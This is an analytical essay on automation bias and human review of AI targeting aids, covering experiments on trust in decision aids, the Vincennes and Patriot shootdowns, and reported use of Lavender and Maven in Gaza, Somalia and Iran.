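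Suppose a patrol meets 50 enemies and 50 friends, and 80% of the friends' transponders work (the numbers are invented). The device gets no reply from 60 people, 50 of them enemies, so someone who doesn't reply has an 83% chance of being an enemy. In a village with 10 enemies, 40 friends and 50 civilians, the device gets no reply from 68 people, and the chance is only 15%. A soldier who treats no reply as "hostile" could do fairly well on the patrol but kill mostly civilians in the village.

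Wang, Jamieson and Hollands examined whether people use such an aid better when they know how reliable it is. They measured reliance from whom participants shot. Signal detection theory separates the ability to tell enemies from friends, called sensitivity, from the general willingness to shoot, called response bias. Someone who shoots 90% of enemies and 20% of friends is about as good at telling them apart as someone who shoots 80% of enemies and 10% of friends, but is more willing to shoot. The researchers calculated the ideal willingness to shoot from the share of enemies and the rewards and penalties in the simulation, then compared participants with this ideal to see whether they relied on the aid too much or too little.

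Participants had difficulty estimating the aid's reliability. Those who thought it was reliable tended to trust it, and those who trusted it tended to rely on it, but their beliefs about its reliability were not closely related to how they used it. Bryant reports that telling participants the true reliability led them to trust and rely on the aid appropriately. This suggests that showing reliability on a targeting screen could help, though participants were told an overall rate, not a score for each target.

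A second experiment varied how the aid was switched on and what its feedback looked like. These changes affected how much people said they trusted the aid but generally not how much they relied on it. A buyer who asks soldiers which of two displays they trust more may therefore learn little about which one they will rely on more.

The third experiment, reported by Neyedli, Hollands and Jamieson, compared ways of showing reliability. Participants were better at telling enemies from friends when a symbol faded as reliability fell. They also relied on the aid more appropriately when one display combined the identification with its reliability than when the two were separate. On a targeting screen, this would favour putting the score on the box around the object rather than in a side panel. The fading symbol did better than one might expect, given that the Dutch analysts misread shaded links,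 so designers should probably test each use of shading separately.

Soldiers' expectations also affect whom they shoot. In another Canadian experiment, 28 reservists patrolled a simulated village after reading a short briefing, which in some rounds warned of a general threat. The warning made them more likely to report an enemy, but not significantly better at spotting real ones. They also mistook friends and civilians for enemies somewhat more often, although this effect was marginal. A decision aid that proposes a particular person as a target gives a much more specific warning than that briefing.

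### A threat estimate above each target

Newer experiments use displays that look more like current targeting software. *Analyzing the Impact of Improved Situational Awareness on Command and Control* (2025) tested two ways of showing uncertainty about AI-identified targets on a tactical map. One printed the probabilities in a label beside each symbol. The other showed a dot that revealed the details only when the user hovered over it. Users with the labels had the best situational awareness, and the labels ensured that they read all the relevant probabilities.

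This fits the earlier finding that readers of intelligence reports often don't open a legend. But the sample was small, and the simulation paused at decision points while the researchers assessed what users knew. Users who are more aware during a pause won't necessarily reject more wrong targets when the scenario keeps moving.

*Visualizing Uncertain Real Time Threat Information in Augmented Reality Aided Target Recognition* (Gardony, Whitig and Okano, 2024) reports a virtual reality experiment with 36 active-duty American soldiers, 29 of whom were included in the analysis. In each trial, a figure in camouflage walked toward the soldier along a street, starting 50 or 75 metres away. The soldier had to decide quickly whether the camouflage was friendly or enemy while also watching the windows for a civilian. Some patterns were clear, and others blended the two sides' camouflage.

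A box always surrounded the figure. In some rounds, a threat estimate also appeared above the box, either as a bar that filled up or as a row of ten dots. The estimate changed ten times a second and became more accurate as the figure approached. Soldiers took 3.3 seconds on average to answer.

There was little evidence that the estimates changed the overall error rate, but they seemed to change which errors soldiers made about distant figures in clear camouflage. The table shows how often each answer was wrong.

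| Display | Wrong when the soldier answered "enemy" | Wrong when the soldier answered "friendly" |
|---|---|---|
| Box only | 18% | 38% |
| Box and bar | 39% | 39% |
| Box and ten dots | 33% | 37% |

Soldiers were cautious about calling anyone an enemy when the display showed only the box. Gardony and colleagues attribute this to military training in avoiding friendly fire. The caution disappeared when the display also showed either estimate, except for nearby figures in clear camouflage.

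The exact sizes of these effects are uncertain. The printed range for the bar's 39% doesn't include 39%, so the dots are the safer comparison, but their range (20% to 47%) overlaps with the range for the box alone (6% to 34%). The pattern is still worrying because soldiers seem to have relied on the estimate most when the figure was far away, which is also when the estimate was least accurate. A military buyer who looked only at total errors would have concluded that the display was harmless, even though a larger share of the people soldiers called enemies may have been friends.

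The ten dots also lost information, as verbal phrases do, because the software rounded each estimate to the nearest 10%. Estimates of 86% and 94% would both appear as nine dots, although only 94% meets a 90% threshold.

Visibility also significantly affected shooting decisions with real rifles. In *The Effects of Degraded Vision and Automatic Combat Identification Reliability*, twelve military police soldiers wore goggles that let through different amounts of light and fired M16s fitted with an identification aid that was 100% or 60% reliable.

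### Random advice about whom to kill

The most alarming results come from *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024). In the first experiment, 135 students flew a simulated drone to twelve places and decided at each one whether to fire a missile. At the start they saw pictures of civilians, including children, and of the damage from a drone strike. The researchers told them that sparing an enemy would also lead to civilian deaths, so never firing was not a safe choice.

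At each place, the student saw eight aerial photographs for 0.65 seconds each, four with an "enemy" symbol and four with an "ally" symbol. One photograph then reappeared without its symbol, and the student had to remember which symbol it had carried. After the student answered and rated their confidence, a humanoid robot gave its opinion. The student could then change the answer before choosing whether to fire.

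The robot agreed with half of each student's answers and disagreed with the other half, without analysing the photographs and regardless of which answers were right. When it disagreed, students reversed their identification 58.3% of the time. Their first answers had been right 72.1% of the time, but after the robot disagreed, their accuracy was 53.8%. In 61.9% of these cases, the student's final choice about firing went against their first identification.

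A second experiment with 423 adults online produced more reversals (67.3%). When the adviser disagreed, accuracy fell from 65.0% to 41.3%, which is worse than chance. The adviser's appearance made little difference. People reversed 67.9% of their identifications for an animated humanoid and 65.1% for a machine that gave its advice in a text box, so making a decision aid look less human would probably do little to protect its users.

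In both experiments, participants were more likely to abandon a wrong first answer than a right one, and less likely to reverse an answer of "ally" than one of "enemy". The second tendency suggests that people resist bad advice to kill somewhat more than bad advice to hold fire. The overall reversal rates combine reversals in both directions.

Switching could also have been reasonable. If two advisers make independent errors on a question with two equally likely answers, it is best to follow the one who is right more often. If the robot was right more than 72% of the time, a student who was right 72% of the time should therefore have switched whenever it disagreed. But the students didn't know how accurate the robot was. It told them that it could make mistakes, but they never found out whether any answer was right, and the researchers had programmed it to agree with them in the practice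 round. In the second experiment, participants rated the adviser's ability at the task at 3.8 out of 5 and their own at 2.9. Their behaviour was consistent with believing that the adviser was better, but they had no good reason to believe it.

The adviser's agreement also misled participants. When it agreed with them and they kept their answer, their confidence rose by about 16 points on a 100-point scale, although the agreement was as random as the disagreement.

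Holbrook and colleagues didn't intend the task to resemble real targeting, and their participants were not soldiers. The participants had to rely on their memory of a symbol, whereas a reviewer can usually look at the video again. The experiment is therefore strong evidence about what people do when they are unsure and can't check, but weaker evidence about review in general.

### Cadets and the general public

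In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin reached a more hopeful conclusion about future officers. They compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 members of the public from nine countries, all aged 25 or under with some university education. Participants identified aircraft as friendly or enemy from the taper of the wings and the shape of the wing tips and tail.

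After five practice rounds with feedback, each person had 7 or 10 seconds to classify each of ten aircraft. In most rounds they then received advice from a supposed AI or human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers decided at random whether the advice was right. In the five easier rounds, people could see enough of the aircraft to check it against a guide. In the harder rounds, one of the three features could be completely hidden.

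In the easier rounds, cadets switched to a wrong AI answer in 3.9% of trials and civilians in 9.0%. These percentages understate the danger of bad advice because they include all the easier trials with AI advice (516 for the cadets and 1,592 for the civilians). In about half of those trials the advice was right, so nobody could make this mistake. When Kahn and colleagues looked only at trials with wrong advice and adjusted for differences such as age and practice scores, the rates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for civilians, so the cadets still made the mistake less than half as often.

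The figures for algorithm aversion have a bigger problem. The paper counts 229 rejections of correct advice among the cadets and 718 among the civilians, or 44.4% and 45.1% of the easier AI trials. The advice was correct in only about half of the trials, so these figures would mean both groups rejected about 90% of the correct advice.

The most likely explanation is that the count includes people whose first answer already matched the advice, so they had no reason to switch. If the cadets' first answers were right as often as in practice (77%), they would have needed correcting in only about 60 of the roughly 258 trials with correct advice, and would have accepted the correction in about half of those. This estimate is rough because the practice rounds had no time limit. But if the count does include people who had no reason to switch, the nearly identical figures of 44.4% and 45.1% don't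 show that cadets and civilians were equally averse to good advice.

The experiment also included a kind of confidence label. The "high confidence" adviser had undergone "extensive testing and training" for the task, while the "low confidence" one was still being tested and trained. Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often after advice labeled "high confidence", which Kahn and colleagues take as a sign of well-calibrated trust.

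The cadets sensibly followed the tested adviser more than the untested one, but both were wrong equally often, so this did not make the cadets more accurate. The label described the adviser's history and was the same for easy and difficult aircraft. A reviewer who sees 0.94 for one vehicle and 0.70 for the next has to judge how much the difference means, which the experiment didn't test.

Training may not explain the cadets' advantage either. The civilians took the survey in 2022 and the West Point cadets in 2025, after chatbots had become common. The civilians scored 52% in the practice rounds, about what they would get by guessing between two answers, so many may not have understood or cared about the task. Adjusting for practice scores and knowledge of AI did not remove the difference between the groups, and neither factor significantly predicted who followed wrong advice. The cadets'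 advantage could come from military training, motivation or their attitude to machines. More cadets disagreed than agreed that AI is more accurate than humans, while more civilians agreed than disagreed.

### When approval is the only measure

*Black Box Warfare* (2026) reports an experiment that more closely resembles the job of approving strikes. 2,015 Israeli military personnel used a replica of a targeting interface. They were less willing to approve a strike based on intelligence from a machine than on intelligence from people, but this gap closed when the interface showed more detail.

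A lower approval rate doesn't by itself show that reviewers are judging better. They may be rejecting more of the incorrect recommendations, or they may be doing no better than someone who rejects recommendations at random. To tell the difference, an experiment must include incorrect recommendations and report how often reviewers reject them.

The effect of detail is similarly uncertain. Extra detail might have helped the Israeli personnel check the machine's claims, so approving more strikes could be reasonable. It might also have made the claims more convincing without making them easier to check, as longer explanations from language models did in the laboratory. Approval rates can show that people treat machines and human analysts differently, but not that people are better at catching the mistakes of one than the other.

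### Moral advice after three months together

Most participants in these experiments had only just met their adviser, but *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025) studied 62 American military cadets who had worked with theirs for three months. In a course on military strategy, 41 cadets had a robot assistant and 21 had a human one. Both kinds helped gather intelligence, validate targets and analyse threats in a simulated command centre.

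After a final simulation, the cadets faced a moral choice about a hypothetical war. The five options ranged from sacrificing all the soldiers to save all the civilians, with 6 million deaths, to sacrificing all the civilians to save all the soldiers, with 4 million deaths. The cadets first chose by themselves. They chose again after their assistant advised them in writing to minimise total deaths, which favoured sacrificing the civilians, and a third time after it gave the opposite advice, to minimise civilian deaths.

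After the first advice, 30 of the 62 cadets (48.4%) changed their answer, and the median answer moved one step toward sacrificing civilians. The rates were nearly identical for cadets advised by the robot (20 of 41) and by the human (10 of 21), though with groups this small, the true difference could be as large as 25 points in either direction. After the second advice, 28 of those 30 changed their answer again. In total, 34 cadets moved toward protecting civilians after the second advice, and none moved the other way.

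The cadets did not think of themselves as obeying, and no more than 8% of their written explanations at either stage mentioned anything like following the adviser's orders. Some rejected the robot's authority, and one wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." Others had changed their answer and cited the lower number of deaths, as if the argument had been their own. Influence is therefore hard to detect by asking reviewers whether the machine affected them.

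The experiment doesn't measure overreliance as the others do, because the dilemma had no agreed right answer. It also had no group that reconsidered the choice without advice, so some cadets might have changed their minds anyway. The advice didn't permanently change the cadets' values. About two-thirds ended exactly where they had started, and nearly all the rest ended up more protective of civilians. The adviser seems to have drawn their attention to one consideration and then to another. A decision aid could also direct attention by showing a target's military value in large type and mentioning the people living next door in a footnote.

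### Why the results differ

The experiments seem to give conflicting results on whether people defer to machines too much or too little. The table shows how often participants changed their answers after receiving advice, and which cases each figure covers.

| Experiment | Participants | Cases counted | Changed their answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holbrook and colleagues, first | 135 students | Adviser disagreed, at random | 58% |
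| Holbrook and colleagues, second | 423 adults online | Adviser disagreed, at random | 67% |
| Kahn and colleagues | 702 young civilians | AI advice was wrong, easier rounds | 18% |
| Kahn and colleagues | 236 cadets | AI advice was wrong, easier rounds | 8% |
| Tossell and colleagues | 62 cadets | First moral advice, no right answer | 48% |

Part of the gap comes from how the researchers counted. The figures from the drone experiments cover only cases where the adviser contradicted the participant, while those from the aircraft experiment also include people who had already made the AI's mistake and so had nothing to change. If first answers were right as often as in practice, cadets gave up a right answer after wrong advice about 11% of the time and civilians about 35%. These rough estimates bring the civilians much closer to the students in the drone experiments.

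Much of the remaining gap probably comes from differences in what people could check. A person can compare an aircraft's tail with a guide while looking at it, but can't do that with a symbol that has already flashed past. Kahn and colleagues left the harder rounds out of their main comparison because people couldn't always verify the advice in them. That was a reasonable way to isolate clear mistakes, but it also removed the cases most like a blurred shape under a tarpaulin. The cadets' 8% is therefore a better guide to reviewing a clear photograph of a tank than to reviewing a claim that a man belongs to an armed group.

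People's confidence in their first answer fits this explanation. In the first drone experiment, students who stood by their identification had rated their confidence at 66 out of 100 on average, compared with 49 for those who gave in. The same person could easily defer too much on one target and too little on the next. Deferring when unsure works if the aid is reliable in those cases, but fog, distance and camouflage can make a target hard for both the person and the aid to identify. Standing firm when sure works only to the extent that the reviewer's confidence is justified, and military officials were badly overconfident.

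The students and cadets all committed to an answer before they saw any advice, and people may be reluctant to take back an answer they have just given. A reviewer of strikes usually sees the machine's proposal before forming an answer. The low rate among the West Point cadets could therefore underestimate how often they would approve a wrong target that software had already marked.

A good aid may cause more automation bias than the bad ones in the experiments. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which reported that people made significantly more automation bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. The advice in the aircraft experiment was wrong half the time. Reviewers whose aid is right 94% of the time would see far fewer errors, but might miss a larger share of them.

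Frequent false alarms could have the opposite effect. Knocton, Hunter and colleagues (2021), in *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias*, studied a system that looks for underwater mines in sonar images. They explain that engineers set such systems to flag objects liberally to avoid missing a mine, and that the many false alarms may make operators trust and use the system less. Some apparent aversion may therefore be justified. In the invented farming valley, where only 16% of flags were correct, a reviewer would be right to reject most of them.

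Time pressure alone does not explain the conflicting results well, although *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* found that it makes people rely more on automation. The cadets had only 7 or 10 seconds per aircraft and rarely gave in to wrong advice, while the students usually gave in even though they could think about the final photograph for as long as they liked. The difference is that the students no longer had their evidence when they began to think.

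The face-matching results also show that a rise in confidence after advice can be justified. Participants described 34% of their first decisions as definite and 44% of their final ones, and accuracy in those decisions rose from 74% to 87%. But the students with the drone became more confident after agreement that carried no information. The two kinds of reassurance might feel much the same to reviewers, so they need outside information about the aid's accuracy to tell them apart.

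High stakes do not reliably stop people from following bad advice. The students in the drone task saw pictures of the children they might kill and said they took the task seriously, but they still followed random advice. Nobody could die in these experiments, though, and a real commander also has a career, a legal officer and a conscience to think about. None of the experiments could reproduce that pressure, which could make a commander more careful or more eager to shift some of the blame to a machine.

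The experiments also did not reproduce the fatigue of a long shift. *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing*, a study of undersea threat detection, found that automatic cues did not improve performance when people were alert, but kept detection from getting worse as they tired. However, tired participants became more confident in their false alarms, so their confidence was less useful for telling right answers from wrong ones. A tired commander might therefore still read the screen correctly but misjudge when to doubt it.

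## What is known of review in deployed targeting systems

Evidence about reviewers' judgment in approving real strikes comes from official inquiries, leaks and death counts. The people who know most usually can't speak openly. Three older shootdowns by air-defence systems are unusually well documented because governments investigated them.

### The Vincennes and Patriot shootdowns

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when it shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis combat system had tracked the airliner correctly. Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the US military's inquiry, found that its recorded data showed an aircraft climbing and sending a civilian transponder code. But crew members had reported a descending F-14 fighter. The captain fired about seven minutes after the airliner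 took off.

Fogarty's team blamed stress and "scenario fulfilment", the tendency to distort information to fit what one expects. The crew knew that Iran had moved F-14s to the airfield the airliner came from. The display also made the mistake hard to notice, because the large screens in front of the captain didn't show altitude. Somebody had to compare successive figures on a small readout to learn whether the aircraft was climbing.

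Iran never accepted that the shootdown was an honest mistake, and the captain of a nearby American frigate publicly criticised the Vincennes as too aggressive. Neither disputed that the airliner was climbing. The crew misread or misreported the correct altitude rather than deciding to distrust it, so this wasn't ordinary algorithm aversion. Training them to be more sceptical of machines would probably not have helped.

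During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot crews acted on wrong classifications that the system displayed without a probability. In March a Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado jet, killing both crew members, because the system had classified it as a missile that homes in on radar. In April Patriots shot down an American F/A-18 and killed its pilot after the system had misclassified it as a ballistic missile.

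British investigators found that Patriot's criteria for recognising radar-homing missiles were too broad and that the Tornado's identification equipment had probably failed. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide, and they had been trained to react quickly and trust the system. In 2005 a task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, concluded that Patriot's largely automatic procedures suited a heavy missile attack. But Iraq fired few missiles, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, so even a very low rate of misclassification was likely to kill friendly aircrew eventually.

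In *The Triage Trap*, Talbert (2026) writes that human observations contradicted Patriot's automatic classifications and that the crews gave the classifications more weight. A display of the system's uncertainty might have helped them. But they were also trusting the system as their instructors had taught them to, and a new display alone would not have changed that.

### What officers said about Lavender

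Lavender, an Israeli system that reportedly scores people in Gaza, is the best-known case of reviewers approving targets proposed by AI. Much of the evidence comes from *'Lavender'* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for +972 Magazine and Local Call for which Abraham interviewed six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers. Fortune could not verify their accounts, according to its newsletter *Israel's reported use of AI in its Gaza war* (Meyer, 2024).

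According to the officers, Lavender learned the characteristics of known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, then rated almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be militants. At its peak it marked about 37,000 people as possible targets. About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred selections and judged that 90% were affiliated with Hamas. The army then let officers adopt the lists without examining the evidence behind each name.

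A senior officer whom Abraham calls B. said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, checking only that it was a man, sometimes by listening to a voice. The army assumed that any woman on the list was a mistake. B. said he contributed nothing as a human except "a stamp of approval".

Checking that each target is a man removes some errors without removing valid targets, but it probably misses most errors. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 of 1,000 names are wrong and 20 of those 100 are women. The check leaves 80 wrong names out of 980, which lowers the error rate from 10% to 8.2%. B. said most of Lavender's mistakes happened when a militant gave his phone to a son, a brother or some other man. Checking the target's sex would catch none of those mistakes.

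The 10% error rate is also uncertain. The sample doesn't justify applying it to all 37,000 names to conclude that 3,700 people were wrongly marked, because the list grew and shrank as the army changed its criteria. The staff compared Lavender with their own intelligence, which could be wrong too, and they checked for affiliation, which can include people who aren't fighters. One source said the training data included employees of Hamas's Internal Security Ministry, whom he did not consider militants. The true share of civilians could therefore have been higher than 10%.

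The officers' accounts are not entirely consistent. One, E., said the army bombed junior militants on a large scale for only a week or two at the start of the war, then stopped mainly to save bombs. If so, the army ended the practice almost as soon as it had approved the automatic use of Lavender's lists. Another source said that a few weeks later, when ground troops entered Gaza, the army began tracking everyone Lavender had marked.

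### The Israeli military's denial

The Israeli military rejects this account. In a statement to the Guardian, the IDF called Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence and denied using AI to identify terrorist operatives or predict whether someone is one. It said its directives require analysts to examine each target independently. *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), a post on the legal blog Opinio Juris, reports that some Israeli academics also describe the AI's output as preliminary material that people later review in a target room. Responding to the film *NAZA*, the military has since repeated that trained people, not AI, make targeting decisions (*IDF targeting decision made by highly trained human operatives, not AI*, The Jerusalem Post).

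Some of the military's statements about its rules could be true alongside the officers' accounts of what they did, because an analyst can skip an examination that a directive requires. The denial that any system makes predictions about people is harder to reconcile with other evidence. Abraham obtained footage of a 2023 lecture in which the head of a military data science centre described software that finds "dangerous people" by their likeness to known militants. "We rank the results and determine the threshold," he said, adding that people make the final decisions.

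A Washington Post investigation, which the NZ Herald reprinted, supports parts of the officers' account. Three people familiar with Lavender told the newspaper that the system scored how likely each person was to belong to a militant group. Two said the military had required two pieces of human intelligence to confirm a prediction, but cut this to one at the start of the war. A soldier said poorly trained colleagues in one division sometimes attacked people with no confirmation.

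The Post's investigation found that vetting a target from Lavender or the Gospel, a related system, took between three minutes and five hours, much longer than B.'s 20 seconds. The two reports may describe different units, weeks or kinds of target. They aren't fully independent, since both rely on anonymous insiders, some of whom may have spoken to both.

### What reached the commander

The score may have disappeared before a target reached the person who approved it. Analysts could click through to the information behind a prediction, but former officials told the Post that reports to senior commanders didn't show whether a finding came from an algorithm or a human source. "Everything was treated as the same," one said, and doubted that even the person who prepared a report always knew the source. A commander who doesn't know that a finding came from an algorithm can't allow for the algorithm's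 known weaknesses, however well its scores are calibrated.

Commanders could also receive targets screened with a very simple display. The soldier who spoke to the Post said his unit had to estimate civilian casualties for the bombing of about 50 buildings in northern Gaza. Analysts estimated how many people were in a district by counting the mobile phones connecting to a nearby tower, then divided that figure by the number estimated to live there. A traffic light on the display turned green if a building's estimated occupancy was 25% or less, which was low enough to pass the target to a commander.

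A green light could still mean that many people were at home. In a building where 40 people normally live, 25% occupancy means ten people. A commander who saw only the colour couldn't tell 25% from 5%, because both showed green. A figure for the whole district could also hide one full building among several empty ones, and the count missed children without phones and anyone whose phone battery was dead.

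Human Rights Watch (2024) similarly found that four digital tools the Israeli military was using in Gaza relied on faulty data and inexact approximations. The military told the Post that its tools had, if anything, reduced harm to civilians and made a human-led process more accurate.

### Moving the threshold

B. said that pressure to produce targets changed the score required for a strike. On days without enough targets, B. said, "we attacked at a lower threshold." RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, a commentary from a British defence think tank, also says the military probably had a threshold for strikes. Neither account gives the threshold's value or the accuracy at each score.

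Lowering the score threshold for a target list adds people who are less likely to be militants than those already on it. Suppose 10,000 people score 90 or more and 95% of them are militants, while another 10,000 score between 80 and 89 and 70% of them are militants (all invented numbers). If officers lower the threshold from 90 to 80, the error rate for the whole list rises from 5% to 17.5%, but among the added names it is 30%. A reviewer who had heard that the system was 95% accurate would greatly underestimate the chance that an added name was wrong.

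Changing the definition of an operative can have the same effect as changing the threshold. B. said the army at times defined a Hamas operative more broadly, and Lavender then began to propose police and civil defence workers. Emelie Andersin, a legal scholar, argues in the Lieber Institute's *Israel’s Use of AI-DSS and Facial Recognition Technology* that this undermines the distinction between fighters and civilians. The broader definition also changes what a score means, though a rating of 90 would look the same on a screen whether it stood for "belongs to the military wing" or "works for the Hamas government".

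Relatively junior people could make such choices. One source told Abraham that when attacks slowed one day, he added about 1,200 people to a system that tracked when targets were at home, on his own initiative. "In retrospect, it seems like a serious decision I made," he said.

### Biased reviewers and permissive orders

Officers who used Lavender said they knew that roughly one name in ten was wrong, and that their orders didn't require them to find out which. Their accounts suggest that automation bias was not the main problem. An officer who spent 20 seconds per target was doing what the army had asked, so clearer scores would have made little difference to his decisions.

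Some officers defended the policy. One argued that in war a junior militant isn't worth an analyst's time and that the army had to accept the machine's margin of error. B. said he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. An angry reviewer might indeed approve targets that a well-tested system would have scored low. That supports using a good system with a fixed threshold, but B.'s own unit lowered the threshold when it ran short of targets.

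Lack of time doesn't fully explain the short reviews either. One person could review all 37,000 names in about 206 hours at 20 seconds each, or in 18,500 hours at half an hour each. The Post reported that the target centre had about 300 soldiers working around the clock, so if they had all shared the work, half-hour reviews would have taken each of them about 62 hours. They had other work, and half an hour may not be enough to establish whether a man is a fighter, but the 20-second reviews still seem to have been partly a matter of priorities.

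The policy on bystanders probably caused more civilian deaths than errors in the scores did. Two officers told Abraham that in the first weeks the army allowed strikes to kill up to 15 or 20 civilians for each junior militant. Suppose 100 strikes kill their targets at home, ten of those targets are civilians, and each strike also kills five bystanders, for a total of 510 civilian deaths. With perfect identification, the army would cancel ten strikes, but the other 90 would still kill 450 civilians. The IDF denies using fixed allowances and says it assesses each strike individually.

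Pressure from commanders can make review a formality even if the written rules stay the same. B. recalled his superiors shouting, "Bring us more targets." Talbert, a US Army Reserve officer and data scientist, argues that people will stop exercising judgment if commanders reward speed and punish hesitation, however the software is designed. He considers "The AI already checked that" one of the most dangerous phrases in an operations centre.

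He also describes a failure that happens before anyone reviews a target. If software shows a commander one building and filters out the alternatives, the commander can't consider them. In a training exercise, Talbert played on the side of an enemy that used AI to watch hotel cameras. The system gave low priority to the feed that showed a man leaving by a side exit with his head down, so anyone reviewing only its top matches would have missed him. An analyst later rewound the footage by hand and recognised his walk.

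An organisation can also lose the people best able to challenge its software's output. According to the Post's sources, Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence division, cut its Arabic specialists and removed several leaders it considered resistant to AI. An audit found that one of its language tools was less accurate than a human officer. Hamas members often used *batikh*, Arabic for watermelon, as a code word for a bomb, and the software couldn't tell those conversations from ones about fruit. A reviewer who doesn't speak Arabic couldn't correct that mistake, however much time the army allowed.

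Ben Daniel (2026) argues in *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible* that AI made mass bombardment look like thousands of legally defensible decisions. On this more cynical view, the army keeps a human reviewer who checks almost nothing because a 20-second approval puts a person's decision on record, even if it catches no errors. The officers' accounts are consistent with this, but they fit equally well with the simpler explanation that the army wanted targets quickly and thought a 10% error rate acceptable.

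### Maven in Somalia and Syria

The United States was using AI to find targets years before the war in Gaza. American special forces received Maven's computer vision in December 2017, according to Katrina Manson's 2026 book *Project Maven*. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an analysis for the monitoring group Airwars, compares Somalia in the two years before Maven arrived with the two years after, using reports of alleged American strikes and civilian casualties collected by Airwars. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) summarises the figures.

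| | Two years before Maven | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with reported civilian casualties | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

The larger number of strikes could explain most of the increase in deaths. At the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, so the larger number of strikes would account for about 35 of the 54 additional deaths and the higher toll per strike for the other 19. The share of strikes that harmed civilians also rose, from roughly 9 of 64 to at least 31 of 153, but with so few strikes, a difference that size could easily be due to chance.

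The comparison doesn't isolate Maven's effect. Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump had designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities", which loosened the near-certainty standard for strikes there. His administration also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and the military began using private contractors more. Any of these changes could have increased both the number of strikes and the harm from each one. Some strikes in the "before" period probably also took place under the looser rules.

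*When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026), written for The Intercept, concludes that there is no evidence for advocates' claims that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. This conclusion is fair, but it doesn't mean that Maven increased harm. The Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI, so Shabibi couldn't compare strikes that used Maven with strikes that didn't. More strikes would be consistent with Maven's purpose of finding more targets faster. A spokesperson for Palantir, which makes the Maven Smart System, called the technology critical to protecting civilians.

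According to Manson, Maven's first models had a detection accuracy below 30%, and at times below 10%, in new terrain with uncertain conditions. Those figures may not apply to Somalia, because Maven's developers had first trained it on thousands of hours of drone video from there. Colin Carroll, who led Maven's integration, told Manson that Somalia was "more of a free-for-all" than better-known American conflicts. In Manson's words, "the operational risks of messing up weren't as high." An armed force that holds this view may test a new aid where mistakes attract the least attention, which is also where outsiders are least likely to learn how often it was wrong.

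A 2019 strike in Syria is one of the few that a public account links to a specific AI detection. While American special forces were raiding the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, Maven detected a vehicle nearby that human observers had missed. The ground commander then called in an attack. It killed two men and blew off the right arm of a third, Barakat, who said they were farm labourers driving home from an olive press. The US military rejected Barakat's claim of harm and never released the results of a second review.

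Maven correctly detected a vehicle. If Barakat's account is true, the mistake was to conclude that the men in it were a threat, and even a perfectly calibrated confidence score for "vehicle" would not have helped with that. The public accounts don't establish what the commander saw on a screen or what other information he had. They do suggest that an aid that detects more objects also gives people more occasions to misjudge them, a problem that rejection rates would not measure.

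### The 2026 war with Iran

The American military was using Maven on a much larger scale by 2026, and the deputy secretary of defense has ordered that the Maven Smart System become a "program of record", which gives it a lasting place in the budget. Admiral Cooper promised in the first weeks of the war with Iran that humans would make the final decisions on what to shoot. But the military hasn't published how long the people approving strikes took, which scores they saw or how many proposals they rejected.

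The mistaken strike on a girls' school in Minab has become the main example in the American debate about AI targeting. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) reports a Ukrainian drone developer's opinion that the strike exposed a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare. This opinion is about a type of error and is not evidence that AI chose the school. The reported cause was outdated data, which could also have misled a person working without AI.

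In September 2026, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of decisions made with AI, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026). The experiments with doctors, students and soldiers make this warning plausible. Only the military's own records could establish whether reviewers in the Iran war approved wrong proposals they could have caught.

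### Missing rejections and outcomes

No public source reports both how often reviewers rejected proposals at each score and what the targets turned out to be. The Lavender sources describe how they approved targets but don't say how many they rejected. Airwars' figures for Somalia count strikes and deaths, so they omit every proposal that somebody stopped, including any wrong targets that reviewers rejected at Baledogle, the Somali airbase where Maven was in use.

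Public cases are also a poor sample. Journalists and investigators look into strikes that killed the wrong people, and officers who are uneasy about what they did are probably more likely to talk. The record can therefore show how review fails, but it is almost useless for estimating how often. The Israeli sample of several hundred names comes closest to a measurement of accuracy, but it tested only the software, before the army decided how much checking to require.

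Strikes are getting harder for outsiders to check in at least one theatre, Somalia. The United States carried out at least 104 airstrikes there in 2026 up to the end of November (DeCamp, 2026, *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year*). In 2025 US Africa Command stopped sharing its casualty estimates and civilian harm assessments. *Questions for Congress* (Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn, 2026) proposes that legislators ask defence officials how they use AI in targeting and guard against civilian harm. Legislators could ask for the rejection rate at each score, which the military could calculate from its own logs if the software records each decision. Matching those rates with outcomes would be harder, since for many strikes nobody has established who was killed.

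## Measuring whether reviewers catch errors

An armed force can test whether its reviewers catch errors or just approve recommendations by comparing the share of wrong recommendations they reject with the share of right ones they reject.

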